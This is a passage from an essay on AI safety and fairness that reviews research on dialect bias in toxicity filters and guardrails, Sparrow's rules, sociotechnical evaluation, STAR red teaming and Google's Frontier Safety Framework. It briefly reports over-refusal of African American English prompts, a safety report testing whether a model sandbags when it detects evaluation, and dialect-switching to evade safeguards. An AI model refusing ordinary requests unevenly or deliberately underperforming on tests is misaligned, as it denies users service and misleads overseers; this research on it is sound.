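In April 2026 Google announced a classified AI contract with the Pentagon. In *Why I Left Google DeepMind*, Alex Turner, who worked on technical safety, recounts his attempts to stop it. He wrote a framework of limits and oversight for government contracts, had experts in military and surveillance law review it, and appealed to senior people at Google. By his account, nobody evaluated the framework before the company signed. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori, who had joined DeepMind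 in 2023 to work on electricity grids, resigned in October over Google's military contracts with the United States and Israel.

These cases support much of the sceptic's objection. If an alignment researcher could not get the company to consider limits on a contract, a focus group is unlikely to do better. But the cases don't show that the staff should have prevailed. The Pentagon answers to an elected government, and Birhane and colleagues themselves say that decisions about coercive force need democratic authority, which a few thousand unelected engineers lack. Still, people abroad whom the military's use of AI may harm have no vote in American elections, and an engineer can decline to help harm them without claiming a veto over the government.

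Some of DeepMind's staff in London now want the right to do that. *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that on 12 November 2026 two unions asked the Central Arbitration Committee, the British body that rules on union recognition, to confirm that they had enough support for a ballot. Earlier talks with the company had failed. A union official said that management had treated the talks as box-ticking, while the company said that it had consistently listened to supporters and opponents of a union and had acted in good faith. If the unions win the ballot, the law will require the company to respect the result.

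Steinhorn (2026) reports in *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* that the organisers want a collective agreement allowing staff to refuse certain projects on ethical grounds, especially technology that lets armies automate killing. The vote had not yet taken place at the start of December. Estimates of how many people it would cover range from 1,000 to 1,200, and raters in Nairobi would not be included.

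## Who is harmed when language models are made safer

Human feedback can teach a language model to stop producing abuse, stereotypes and dangerous advice. Developers usually report progress as an average, such as the share of answers that break a rule. When the average falls, most users are probably better off, but some groups may gain less and others may lose. Decolonial critics expect those who lose to be people who already have little power. Several alignment researchers at DeepMind have tested this with their own methods.

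### Tracing 21 risks to their causes

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, describe 21 risks in six areas and explain how the harms in each area arise. All 23 authors gave DeepMind as an affiliation. They included Gabriel, Isaac and Birhane, but also Zac Kenton, first author of DeepMind's survey of misaligned language agents, and Geoffrey Irving, who worked on using AI to help people supervise other AI.

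| Risk area | How the harm arises | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | The model accurately reproduces unjust or abusive patterns in its training text | It defines a family as a married man and woman with children |
| Information hazards | The model reveals or infers private or dangerous information | It gives out somebody's home address |
| Misinformation | The model treats false or poor information as likely | It gives bad medical advice |
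| Malicious uses | People use the model to cause harm | A fraudster writes personalised scam emails |
| Human-computer interaction | Users trust the model too much because it talks like a person | An anxious user takes a chatbot for a qualified therapist |
| Automation, access and environment | Widely used products benefit some groups more than others | Customer service workers end up checking a chatbot's answers all day |

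Knowing what causes a harm can suggest a remedy. If a model gives out an address because it was in the training text, developers can remove such details before training. But Weidinger and colleagues warn that the source of a problem isn't always the easiest place to fix it. Harms in the first area are awkward for engineers because the model causes them by succeeding at its task.

The list carries over several decolonial concerns. A model may work badly in the language a group uses, or on questions about that group, such as those about Kurdish history. More than 80 million people speak Javanese, yet nobody had made a systematic effort to create labelled training data for it. Companies find it easier to build products for people whose language the model handles well, so those people get most of the benefits. Weidinger and colleagues attribute the neglect of some languages partly to commercial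 incentives, because companies have less reason to support a language if its speakers can use the product in English. A decolonial critic would also ask how English became the language these speakers fall back on.

The list covers labour only partly. It includes worse jobs for people who work alongside language models. It leaves out the working conditions of data annotators and the supply chains for hardware, because it deals with using models rather than training them. Mohamed and colleagues had made annotators their first example of exploitation. Leaving them out matters for safety in particular, because annotators have to read a great deal of abuse to teach a model to avoid it.

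Weidinger and colleagues cite the decolonial paper in support of dialogue with affected communities, and they acknowledge that training text records past injustice. But in the list they treat history mainly as a flaw in the data, and they say less about why only some people are in a position to choose the data.

### What an average can hide

A safety measure can fail one group without anyone noticing. Suppose a chatbot's filter screens 10,000 harmless messages, 1,000 of them in a minority dialect.

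| | Harmless messages | Wrongly blocked | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority English | 9,000 | 450 | 5% |
| Dialect | 1,000 | 250 | 25% |
| All messages | 10,000 | 700 | 7% |

A developer who sees only the 7 per cent might reasonably think the filter works well. Suppose retraining then lowers the error rate to 3 per cent for majority English but raises it to 30 per cent for the dialect. The filter now wrongly blocks 570 messages, so the average error rate has fallen to 5.7 per cent even though dialect speakers are worse off.

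To see the gap, the developer would need to know what the filter did with each message in a sample, which dialect the message was in, and whether it was really harmless. People who know the dialect would have to judge whether it was harmless. The sample would also need extra dialect messages, because a random sample of 200 would contain only about 20. The filter would block five of those on average, but could easily block two or eight by chance. The developer would have to do the same with harmful messages, because a filter can also fail a group by missing abuse written in its dialect.

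Even this could underestimate the problem. Weidinger and colleagues note that users often switch to whatever language or dialect a product handles best, which hides the failure from its developers. They recommend asking people how they change their wording to get a useful answer, rather than whether they can get one.

### What a less toxic model forgets

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, looked for such a gap in a real model. They measured toxicity with Jigsaw's scoring tool Perspective, which defines it as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to drive people out of a discussion. They trained a fairly small language model on web text and tried several ways of making it less toxic. One method removed documents with high toxicity scores before training, and the strictest version kept only 22 per cent of the documents. Another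 had the model write up to four continuations of a text and used the first that a separate classifier labelled safe.

These methods worked very well by the usual measure. The original model produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts for 44 per cent of harmless openings. The strictest training filter reduced this to 17 per cent, and adding the output filter reduced it to 1 per cent. Human raters agreed that toxicity had fallen, but they found that after strong filtering, most continuations that Perspective still scored as very toxic were harmless. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2 per cent of the text that Perspective scored as probably toxic from the model with the strictest training filter.

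Welbl and colleagues then checked what filtering had made the models worse at. They measured loss, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting a text. The original model predicted sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering the training data made the model worse at predicting sentences about the women than about the men. The original model was better at predicting text about Hispanic Americans (3.46) than about European Americans (3.68), but filtering worsened its predictions of text about Hispanic Americans the most. The original model was already worse at predicting tweets in African American English (5.53) than in white-aligned English (4.77), and filtering widened that gap. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021) examined the same kinds of text, and Welbl and colleagues describe their results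 as consistent with it.

Abusive comments often mention the group they target, so a classifier trained on them may treat the group's name as a sign of abuse. Classifiers also tend to give African American English higher toxicity scores. A developer who uses them to clean the training data therefore removes harmless text by and about the people who get the most abuse. African American English made up only about 0.07 per cent of the documents in this collection before the new filtering.

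But speakers of African American English also benefited from filtering. When Welbl and colleagues prompted models with tweets in that dialect, the strictest training filter reduced the chance of a toxic continuation, as scored by Perspective, from 72 to 22 per cent. For tweets in white-aligned English, the chance fell from 59 to 14 per cent. The gap shrank from 13 percentage points to 8, but the risk for African American English went from about 1.2 to about 1.6 times that for white-aligned English. Human raters found similar toxicity in both dialects before and after filtering, but they judged only 100 samples for each combination of model and dialect.

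Reducing average toxicity reduced the toxicity these speakers would encounter, but it also made the model worse at their own way of writing. That tradeoff may suit someone who wants a chatbot to answer questions without insulting her, but not a novelist who wants help with dialogue. A developer can't use a toxicity score to choose between their needs because the score doesn't measure what the novelist loses.

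Loss is an imperfect measure of this damage, as Welbl and colleagues prove for filters that screen a model's output. If a filter accepts at least a share ε of the model's texts of any kind, it can increase the loss per token by at most −ln(ε)/n, where n is the number of tokens in the text. Suppose a filter rejects 99 of every 100 texts about female actors. Each text becomes at most 100 times less likely, and the natural logarithm of 100 is about 4.6. Over a text of 100 tokens, this adds at most 0.046 to the loss per token, which a researcher could easily dismiss, even though a user asking about an actress would notice the filter's effect immediately. A large gap in loss is therefore good evidence of bias, but a small one doesn't rule it out.

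### Sparrow's rules and its stereotypes

Written rules let developers target harms more precisely than a general toxicity score does. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) used 23 rules to train DeepMind's chatbot Sparrow, including bans on threats and on harmful generalisations about groups. They asked each rater to try to make Sparrow break one assigned rule. They used these conversations to train a model that predicts when an answer breaks a rule, and then trained Sparrow to follow the rules and give answers people liked.

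Sparrow broke its rules in only 8 per cent of the conversations in which people tried to make it do so. But training did not help with the rules against stereotypes, insults and microaggressions (small slights against members of a group), or with those against medical and legal advice. Glaese and colleagues suggest several reasons. Sparrow's web searches sometimes returned opinions that supported a stereotype. Many of the people who judged which answers were better had never worked with the rules and may have rewarded answers that broke them.

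They had also collected less data on these rules, to protect the raters who would have had to provoke and read the abuse. Raters could skip a rule without penalty. This treated the raters decently, but it probably made the chatbot less safe for the people the rules were meant to protect. A developer who tracks only how often the chatbot breaks its rules will not see the harm to raters, and may be tempted to improve the chatbot by exposing them to more abuse.

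A chatbot can also be unfair while following every rule. Sparrow might never say that women make bad scientists but still rarely mention a woman when asked about notable scientists. Glaese and colleagues call this a distributional harm. Their rules and training dealt only with instance harms, such as threats, which can be seen in a single answer.

Sparrow's developers tested it for stereotyping with questions about people from different groups. An ambiguous question might describe an old man and a young man in a computer shop and ask which of them was bad with technology, without giving any clue, so the right answer is "I don't know". On such questions, a score of 0 means that the model always declines to guess or that its guesses match and contradict stereotypes equally often, and 1 means it always gives the stereotyped answer. Training raised Sparrow's average score from 0.05 to 0.10. The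 score rose in 10 of 11 categories, with larger effects for age, disability and physical appearance.

Glaese and colleagues think much of the rise came from Sparrow answering "I don't know" less often. Suppose a model declines to guess on 90 of 100 ambiguous questions, and seven of its ten guesses fit the stereotype while three go against it. Its score is (7 − 3)/100, or 0.04. If it declines only 80 times and guesses in the same proportions, 14 guesses fit the stereotype and six go against it, so its score doubles to 0.08. The score rises because the model guesses more often, even though its guesses are no more prejudiced than before. Training a chatbot to please people who want answers could easily have this effect.

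Other results were mixed. On one set of sentences that test whether a model can tell who a pronoun refers to, the model was about 36 percentage points more likely to be right when the right answer fitted a gender stereotype, both before and after training. But when Sparrow could search for evidence, it answered more trivia questions correctly for every demographic category in the largest test, perhaps because looking up a fact depends less on what the model already associates with a group.

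### When nobody has recorded the trait

Researchers could compare dialects because a dialect is visible in the text. *Fairness for Unobserved Characteristics* (Tomasev, McKee and colleagues, including Mohamed, 2021) considers traits that usually don't appear in the data, such as sexual orientation and gender identity. Most fairness tests compare a system's errors between groups, so they can't work if nobody knows who belongs to which group.

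Data collectors sometimes don't think to ask people about their identities. Asking can also be dangerous, because a leaked answer could get someone fired or, in some countries, imprisoned or killed. Privacy laws may forbid the question. Some people's identities change over time or don't fit the categories on a form, so even a safe and well-meant question may produce a misleading record.

Tomasev and colleagues describe a model for finding patients who might benefit from drugs that prevent HIV. In a validation test, it identified 46.4 per cent of the men who went on to contract the virus and none of the women. The researchers could discover this because the records included patients' sex. If the model had missed bisexual men in the same way and the records had not included sexual orientation, the researchers could not have detected the failure by comparing groups. Leaving out a sensitive trait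 protects patients' privacy, but it can make a medical system less accurate for them and prevent anyone from measuring the loss.

A developer could try to guess the missing trait from clinical notes or online behaviour, but a system that guesses who is gay could expose people who have told nobody, and a hostile government could use it to find them. Tomasev and colleagues see more promise in methods that train a system to do well for the worst-served group under many possible groupings, without identifying anyone. These methods may protect people whom the data distinguish in some way, such as by postcode, but are unlikely to help people whose records look like everybody else's.

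Even visible groups can be harmed when a system doesn't account for context. Tomasev and colleagues cite a toxicity detector that routinely rated drag queens as offensive as white supremacists. Drag queens often use mock insults with one another to cope with hostility, and the detector treated these as real insults.

### Measurements from 2026

Sparrow and the filtered models are several generations old. More recent tests have found similar disparities in some safety tools, but not all.

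In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) examined filters that screen requests to image generators. They took 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful prompts in Standard American English and had a language model rewrite them in five other varieties of English. One open-source filter flagged 15.6 per cent of the harmless prompts in the standard variety, 32.4 per cent in African American English and 43.8 per cent in Chicano English. It treated Indian English much like the standard variety, and flagged harmless prompts in Jamaican English less often. Unfamiliar spelling doesn't explain the errors, because adding random typos to the standard prompts hardly changed how many harmless ones the filter flagged.

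OpenAI's moderation filter wrongly flagged almost no harmless prompts in any language variety. But it caught 30.0 per cent of the harmful prompts in Standard American English, compared with 26.9 per cent in African American English and 25.4 per cent in Jamaican English. It also caught a smaller share in Bavarian than in standard German (24.1 against 31.9 per cent), and slightly less in Egyptian than in standard Arabic. These failures leave people less protected from abuse in their own dialect, though they don't silence anyone. The largest disparities came from the tools meant to make the image generator safe. The generator itself, an early version of Stable Diffusion, produced about equally safe pictures for every variety of English.

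In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) tested how safety tools treat text about different groups. They ran sentences from the web through four filters of the kind developers use to clean training data, and through three guardrails, which screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. One of the guardrails, Meta's Llama Guard, flagged 38.1 per cent of the sentences that mentioned transgender people and 21.5 per cent of those that mentioned cisgender people. The figures were 30.1 per cent for women and 19.4 per cent for men. The other two guardrails, from different organisations, showed the same pattern.

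These rates exaggerate how often the guardrails would flag ordinary text, because this part of the test used only sentences that at least one filter had already flagged. The sentences about each group also differed in content. If web pages about women contain more pornography than pages about men, even a guardrail that judged every sentence correctly would flag sentences about women more often. Two linguistics students read 500 sentences and decided which to keep in training data. They would have kept 91.3 per cent of those that the guardrails flagged, which suggests that many of the flags were mistakes, although a sentence can be worth keeping in training data even if a chatbot should not say it.

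Evidence about chatbots themselves is thinner and more mixed. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Meta's Llama 3.1 8B refused 11 per cent of paired prompts in both African American and Standard American English, while GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3 refused almost none. After researchers trained the Llama model to treat the dialects more fairly, it refused fewer prompts in both, but it now refused prompts in African American English nearly twice as often as those in Standard American English (5.46 per cent against 2.85 per cent).

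The disparity may also enter during alignment training. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites earlier research which found that reward models are 4 per cent less accurate on average for texts in African American English and steer conversations towards white mainstream English. A chatbot trained on a reward model's scores learns its preferences, so any bias in them is harder to fix than a faulty filter, which a developer can replace fairly easily.

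The pattern therefore persists in some of the tools that developers use to make models safe. None of these tests covers the leading chatbots of late 2026, which may do better or worse. The results vary so much between tools that a developer can't know how its own system handles a dialect without testing that system.

### Can better data fix it?

A technical safety researcher can accept these findings and still regard the disparities as ordinary specification errors. The developers wanted to block abuse but built a filter that blocks whatever resembles the abuse in its training data. If most of the harmless examples were in standard English, the filter could learn little about what harmless dialect looks like. The remedy is better examples, much as the hospital algorithm needed a better target. Welbl and colleagues take a similar view of their own results, calling the trade-off "not necessarily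 unavoidable" if researchers can build less biased classifiers.

Kim and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. They trained their own filter on Standard American English alone. Its accuracy averaged 95.0 per cent but was only 68.2 per cent for the worst-served group. When they trained it on equal amounts of all six varieties, accuracy for the worst-served group rose to 99.95 per cent and the gap in false alarms disappeared.

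They consider it practically infeasible to collect balanced data for marginalised dialects, but their own results suggest that developers may not need balance. When dialect made up just 1 per cent of the training data, roughly 40 prompts out of 4,150, the average gap in false alarms was already below 0.2 percentage points. At half a per cent, the gap was 5.2 points, and repeating the dialect examples more often during training reduced it to 3.0. Real speech would be harder to filter, because a language model wrote all the dialect prompts, and the harmless and harmful prompts came from different collections, which may have made them easy to tell apart. Forty sentences from real speakers probably wouldn't be enough, but the cost of collecting enough may still be modest for a large company.

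Better data can't settle cases where people disagree about the right answer. The students who worked with Stranisci and colleagues wanted to remove 41 sentences that they thought treated sex workers as sexual commodities. They wanted to keep 22 others, some of them also advertisements, because removing them would make sex workers less visible. Reclaimed slurs raise a similar problem. Welbl and colleagues decided that a language model should not use them, even where members of the group safely can, because a model has no identity. They acknowledged that this would be the wrong choice for some applications. More examples will teach a filter to apply such a decision consistently, but somebody has to make the decision first, and the people the words describe have a strong claim to take part.

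Speakers of a dialect would also have to supply their messages to build the dataset, and some would have to read abuse aimed at them in order to label it. They might refuse or set conditions, as Māori speakers did with their recordings. For traits such as sexual orientation, it may be safest not to collect the data at all. Tomasev and colleagues say that treating fairness as a purely technical problem, solved by more data or different calculations, is ethically problematic, especially in medicine. They want researchers to work closely with patients and doctors as well.

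The technical reply correctly explains what causes many of these errors and how developers could correct them, but not why they last. Researchers had published evidence by 2019 that toxicity classifiers were biased against African American English, and Kim and colleagues still found a filter with a similar fault in 2026. One reason may be that developers have little to gain from fixing such faults. In the invented example, reducing the error rate for dialect speakers from 25 to 5 per cent would lower the average from 7 to 5 per cent. The developer could achieve almost the same average by reducing the majority's rate from 5 to 2.8 per cent, without collecting any messages in the dialect.

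## What a safety evaluation should measure

Testing a filter on each dialect shows a developer whose messages it wrongly blocks, but not what those people do next, such as whether they reword the message or give up and go without something they needed. "Decolonial AI" (2020) asked researchers to consider social safety together with technical safety, which requires testing the effects of a system's use as well as its outputs.

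### Accurate tools in faulty institutions

Researchers outside DeepMind argued for such tests in the same year. In *Steps Towards Value-Aligned Systems* (2020), Osoba, Boudreaux and Yeung of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, complained that work on alignment concentrated on individual algorithms, when the goal was a just institution.

One of their examples is a tool that flags high-risk cases for child welfare workers. It was more accurate than the existing procedure, but the workers overrode it more often than seemed justified. The researchers who built it did not yet know why. An audit of the tool alone would have missed this problem. They also cite predictive policing, where a feedback loop appeared in simulations even when the algorithm looked fair. The fault lies in earlier decisions about where to look for crime, so a check of the current algorithm may not find it.

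Osoba and colleagues at RAND recommend mapping the decisions an institution makes. Their map of American criminal justice includes pretrial detention, sentencing, treatment and parole. Investigators can use such a map to trace a bad outcome to the step that caused it. They can also consider remedies other than a better algorithm, such as closer oversight or compensation for people the system has wronged. But the researchers admit that people who take this approach, themselves included, often end up using the map to pick a single algorithm to audit.

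The sociotechnical argument comes from systems engineering and doesn't rely on colonial history, so an engineer who finds the theory of coloniality too broad can still accept that a fair tool may do harm in the wrong institution.

### Three layers of testing

Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, turned the idea into a framework for testing systems that produce text, images, audio or video. All 13 authors, including Gabriel and Isaac, worked at Google DeepMind. They cite the decolonial paper among earlier works that describe a gap in how researchers judge safety.

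They also borrow from safety engineering. Engineers in older industries tested each component separately and treated the sum of the results as a verdict on the whole. This works badly where people and software interact freely, because components that each work as intended can still cause an accident together. The framework therefore has three layers, each of which adds more context:

- Capability covers what a system and its technical parts do in isolation, including its outputs, its training data and its filters.
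- Human interaction covers what happens to people who use the system or are exposed to its outputs, and whether it works better for some of them than for others.
- Systemic impact covers effects on institutions, the economy and the natural environment.

Researchers can work on all three at once, and the same risk can appear in each. DeepMind's 2024 report on advanced AI assistants later used the same framework.

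The framework also covers the working conditions of the people who label data, which DeepMind's 2021 list of 21 risks left out. The 2023 paper gives unfairly paid annotation as an example of socioeconomic harm. It suggests surveys and interviews to find out how reading harmful material affects annotators.

Weidinger and colleagues illustrate the layers with the example of misinformation. A capability test can measure how often a model gets facts wrong. Whether anyone is misled depends on who uses the model and how the product presents its answers. Wider damage depends partly on whether people have other sources they can trust.

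Suppose a health ministry has to choose between two chatbots that answer parents' questions about fever in young children. Testers ask each one the same 1,000 questions. Chatbot A gives 20 false answers and Chatbot B gives 60, so A looks much safer.

Researchers then watch parents use both chatbots. Chatbot A sounds equally confident about everything, and parents act on 16 of its 20 false answers. Chatbot B tells parents to check with a pharmacist before giving any medicine. Most do, and parents act on only 12 of its 60 false answers, so B now looks slightly safer.

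Finally, the ministry considers where it will offer the service. In some districts the nearest pharmacist is a day's journey away. Parents there can't easily check B's answers, and they act on 30 of the false ones.

| | Chatbot A | Chatbot B |
|---|---|---|
| False answers per 1,000 questions | 20 | 60 |
| False answers parents act on, with a pharmacist nearby | 16 | 12 |
| False answers parents act on, with no pharmacist nearby | 16 | 30 |

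The ministry could use B in the towns and A elsewhere, or give B's users a nurse to call. The capability test is still useful. If B's developers cut its false answers to 20 and parents kept checking as before, parents would act on 4 of them in the towns and 10 elsewhere, and B would be safer everywhere.

The service may also change conditions in the districts in ways that testing the model could not reveal. If the ministry later closes a nurses' telephone line because the chatbot handles most of the calls, parents will lose the people who used to catch the chatbot's mistakes.

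### What the existing tests cover

Weidinger and colleagues also reviewed the evaluations that researchers had applied to generative AI by 10 October 2023. They found that most tests of social and ethical harms measured capability, and few measured human interaction or systemic impact. Three-quarters of the evaluations tested text, only four tested audio, and none tested video.

A large number of evaluations can make a subject look better covered than it is. The review found 83 evaluations of representation harms, which include stereotyping and abusive language. But 17 per cent of these covered bias about gender and occupation, and several others considered only binary gender or skin colour. They left out age, religion, disability and social class.

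The reviewers collected evaluations that they and their colleagues knew about and left out methods not yet applied to generative AI, so they may have missed relevant work, particularly in the social sciences. But the shortage they describe is plausible, because developers mostly publish capability results when they announce a new model.

Reusing tests probably adds to the imbalance. Researchers created two sets of sentences, Winogender and Winobias, to study how language models interpret pronouns. Other researchers adopted them as general tests of bias, and their narrow focus on gender and jobs then influenced tests of image generators. Another test of stereotyping included the word pair "Norwegian" and "salmon", an association that does little harm, so a test like this can produce a precise score without capturing the harm it is meant to measure.

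### Testers who disagree

Red teaming means having people attack a system to find its failures before somebody else does. Testers who can attack however they like tend to return to weaknesses they already know. A majority vote on the results can also override the judgement of the few people an insult is aimed at. Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2024) tried to solve both problems in *STAR*.

The researchers recruited 313 people and collected 8,360 conversations with a proprietary chatbot in January 2024. A program wrote each tester's instructions by combining up to five elements: the rule to break, how hard to push, the kind of use to imitate, a topic of the tester's choice and, for rules against hate speech and stereotypes, a target group defined by race, gender or both. Because the program picked the combinations at random, the attacks covered most groups fairly evenly, and the researchers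 could compare how the model behaved towards each.

Two other participants judged whether the chatbot had broken the rule, using a four-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely", and explained their reasons. If the tester had targeted a group, the judges normally belonged to it. Medical professionals judged medical conversations, and professional fact-checkers judged those about public affairs. When the two ratings were at least two points apart, a third person read both sets of reasons and added a judgement, and the researchers kept all three judgements.

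Judges from the targeted group said the chatbot had broken the rule against hate speech in 50 per cent of conversations, compared with 41 per cent for judges from outside it. For stereotypes, the figures were 44 and 41 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The combined result is less reliable because the paper gives the outsiders' rate as 30 per cent in one place and 39 per cent in another. Testers from the targeted group were no better than others at making the chatbot fail.

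The written reasons are more useful than the percentages. Members of the targeted group objected more often to indirect references and to "positive" stereotypes. People outside the group seemed more likely to object when the chatbot did not challenge a user's prejudiced remark, and more willing to excuse an answer that contained a disclaimer. These complaints require different corrections, and a developer who kept only the average rating would miss both.

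A higher rate doesn't prove that members of the group judged correctly, since there is no independent measure of how hateful a sentence is. Weidinger and colleagues argue that the people an insult targets are more familiar with it and have more authority to judge it. This is a good reason to give their ratings extra weight, but the raters were applying a company's rules, which they could not change.

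The random combinations also revealed a pattern that separate tests of race and gender would have missed. The chatbot was no more likely to produce hate speech or stereotypes about one race or gender than another, but it was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. The study tested only English, and it fell short of its recruitment targets for non-binary people, Asian men and Hispanic men.

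STAR takes account of the testers' social position in a capability test, but it doesn't observe ordinary use. It compared its conversations with a sample of 3,165 real ones in which users had flagged a chatbot's behaviour as undesirable. About 30 per cent of the flagged conversations fell into a cluster about advice and recommendations, compared with only about 1 per cent of the STAR conversations. Some of this difference was deliberate, because the testers had instructions to look for particular harms. Users may also flag an answer just because it is useless. Still, a developer who relied on red teaming would learn little about the kind of conversation that users complained about most.

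### What Google measures in 2026

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) covers only risks of severe harm, in four areas: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attacks; harmful manipulation; and the combined risks of misalignment and of AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, Google identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum abilities it would need to do so, which Google calls critical capability levels. Google DeepMind published the first version in May 2024. Version 3.1, published in April 2026, adds lower thresholds for some less extreme risks.

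Google tests a new model against the levels before its first release outside the company. If the results cross an alert threshold, staff analyse the risk and prepare a response plan. If the model reaches none of the levels, Google considers it safe enough, as far as these risks go, to develop further and release.

Most of this belongs to the capability layer. Manipulation is partly an exception, because a model manipulates someone only if that person's beliefs or behaviour change. Google DeepMind (2025) added manipulation to the framework, and Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its manipulation evaluations are the basis for testing models such as Gemini 3 Pro.

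Google considers context later, once a model has reached a level for misuse. It then looks at how widely it will release the model, what competing models already offer, and how often similar incidents have happened. It also monitors models after release. But the framework's procedure for assessing a new model doesn't include breaking down results by language, region or group of users.

Google's documentation for its recent model Gemini 4 Argon follows the same plan. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) introduced the company's approach, and the *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (Google, 2026) gives the assessment in more than 90 pages. The report's main chapter covers weapons, cybersecurity, manipulation and loss of control, and includes testing by outside organisations. One part examines whether the model recognises that it is being tested and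 deliberately does badly. The chapter sorts its findings by type of threat rather than by user group or region, such as Kiswahili speakers or East Africa.

That is a weakness even by the framework's own standard. The filters Kim and colleagues tested caught a larger share of harmful requests in some dialects than in others. If a safeguard against weapons advice has similar gaps, an attacker can switch to a language or dialect where it works badly. Google therefore has a security reason to test each language separately, whether or not it accepts the decolonial argument.

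The framework doesn't cover other harms, which fall under Google's wider safety practices. Google wrote in a 2024 report on its AI work that a published classification of sociotechnical harms had informed its pre-launch risk assessments. Its safety reporting has also become more detailed, but Kahn and Nolan report in *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* that the company published the model's safety report weeks after releasing the model, and that an expert on AI governance called the report "meager".

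Google at first withheld Argon from the public, according to Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Weidinger and colleagues count staged release as a way to study systemic impact, but it works only if someone studies the effects and the first users resemble later users. A limited release meant to prevent misuse may reveal little about how the model affects parents looking for health advice.

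In August 2026 the Russian technology site iXBT reported that Google would transfer about 90 specialists who assess Gemini's risks from DeepMind to its public policy division. The transfer could make them more independent of the researchers who build the models, but it could also put them under managers responsible for the company's relations with governments.

### The case for narrower tests

For severe risks, Google has good reasons to start by testing what a model can do. A developer can run a capability test before release and repeat it after every change to the model. A study of users takes longer, and some effects on society appear only after years. If a model might help someone make a biological weapon, it would be reckless to wait and measure the results. Developers also have far more control over their models than over pharmacies or police forces, which is partly why Shah and colleagues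 left structural risks out of DeepMind's 2025 safety plan.

A capability test can sometimes rule out a harm without considering who uses the model or where. If a model can't explain how to make a weapon, it can't teach anyone to make one. Google relies on this reasoning when it approves a model that reaches none of the company's capability levels. But the reasoning applies only to harms that require the model to have some ability, and a chatbot gives false health advice because it lacks an ability. A low score on a test of health knowledge is therefore a warning, and even a high score doesn't show that the chatbot is safe, because people may still act on the few answers it gets wrong.

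Weidinger and colleagues accept that effects across the layers can be complex, but argue that developers can often still control them. A company can't open a pharmacy, but it can choose where to offer a chatbot and what the chatbot tells parents who have nobody to ask. It needs to know where the pharmacies are to make those choices well.

Some failures can't be found before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of AI agents that rely on outdated information, a problem that may appear only in real use. A health chatbot could pass every test in January and give dangerous advice in June because doctors had changed the recommended dose. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists assessing downstream impact as a research priority separate from evaluating systems.

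Narrow tests produce clearer numbers, but this is a limited reason to prefer them, because a system can score well on a narrow test and still cause harm. The hospital algorithm, for example, predicted costs very well and still harmed patients. Choosing what to measure is partly a judgement about which harms matter, even when a developer measures only capability.

One advantage of Google's framework is that it ties particular results to action in advance, and sociotechnical evaluation needs to do the same. Weidinger and colleagues also want evaluations to have real consequences, but their three layers don't by themselves determine how many parents may act on false advice before a ministry has to withdraw a chatbot. Somebody has to set that limit before the launch, and the parents have a strong claim to take part in the decision.

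Enforcing the limit would also require information that no single organisation holds. The ministry can count the children who reach hospital too late, but it needs the company's records to find out what the chatbot told their parents.
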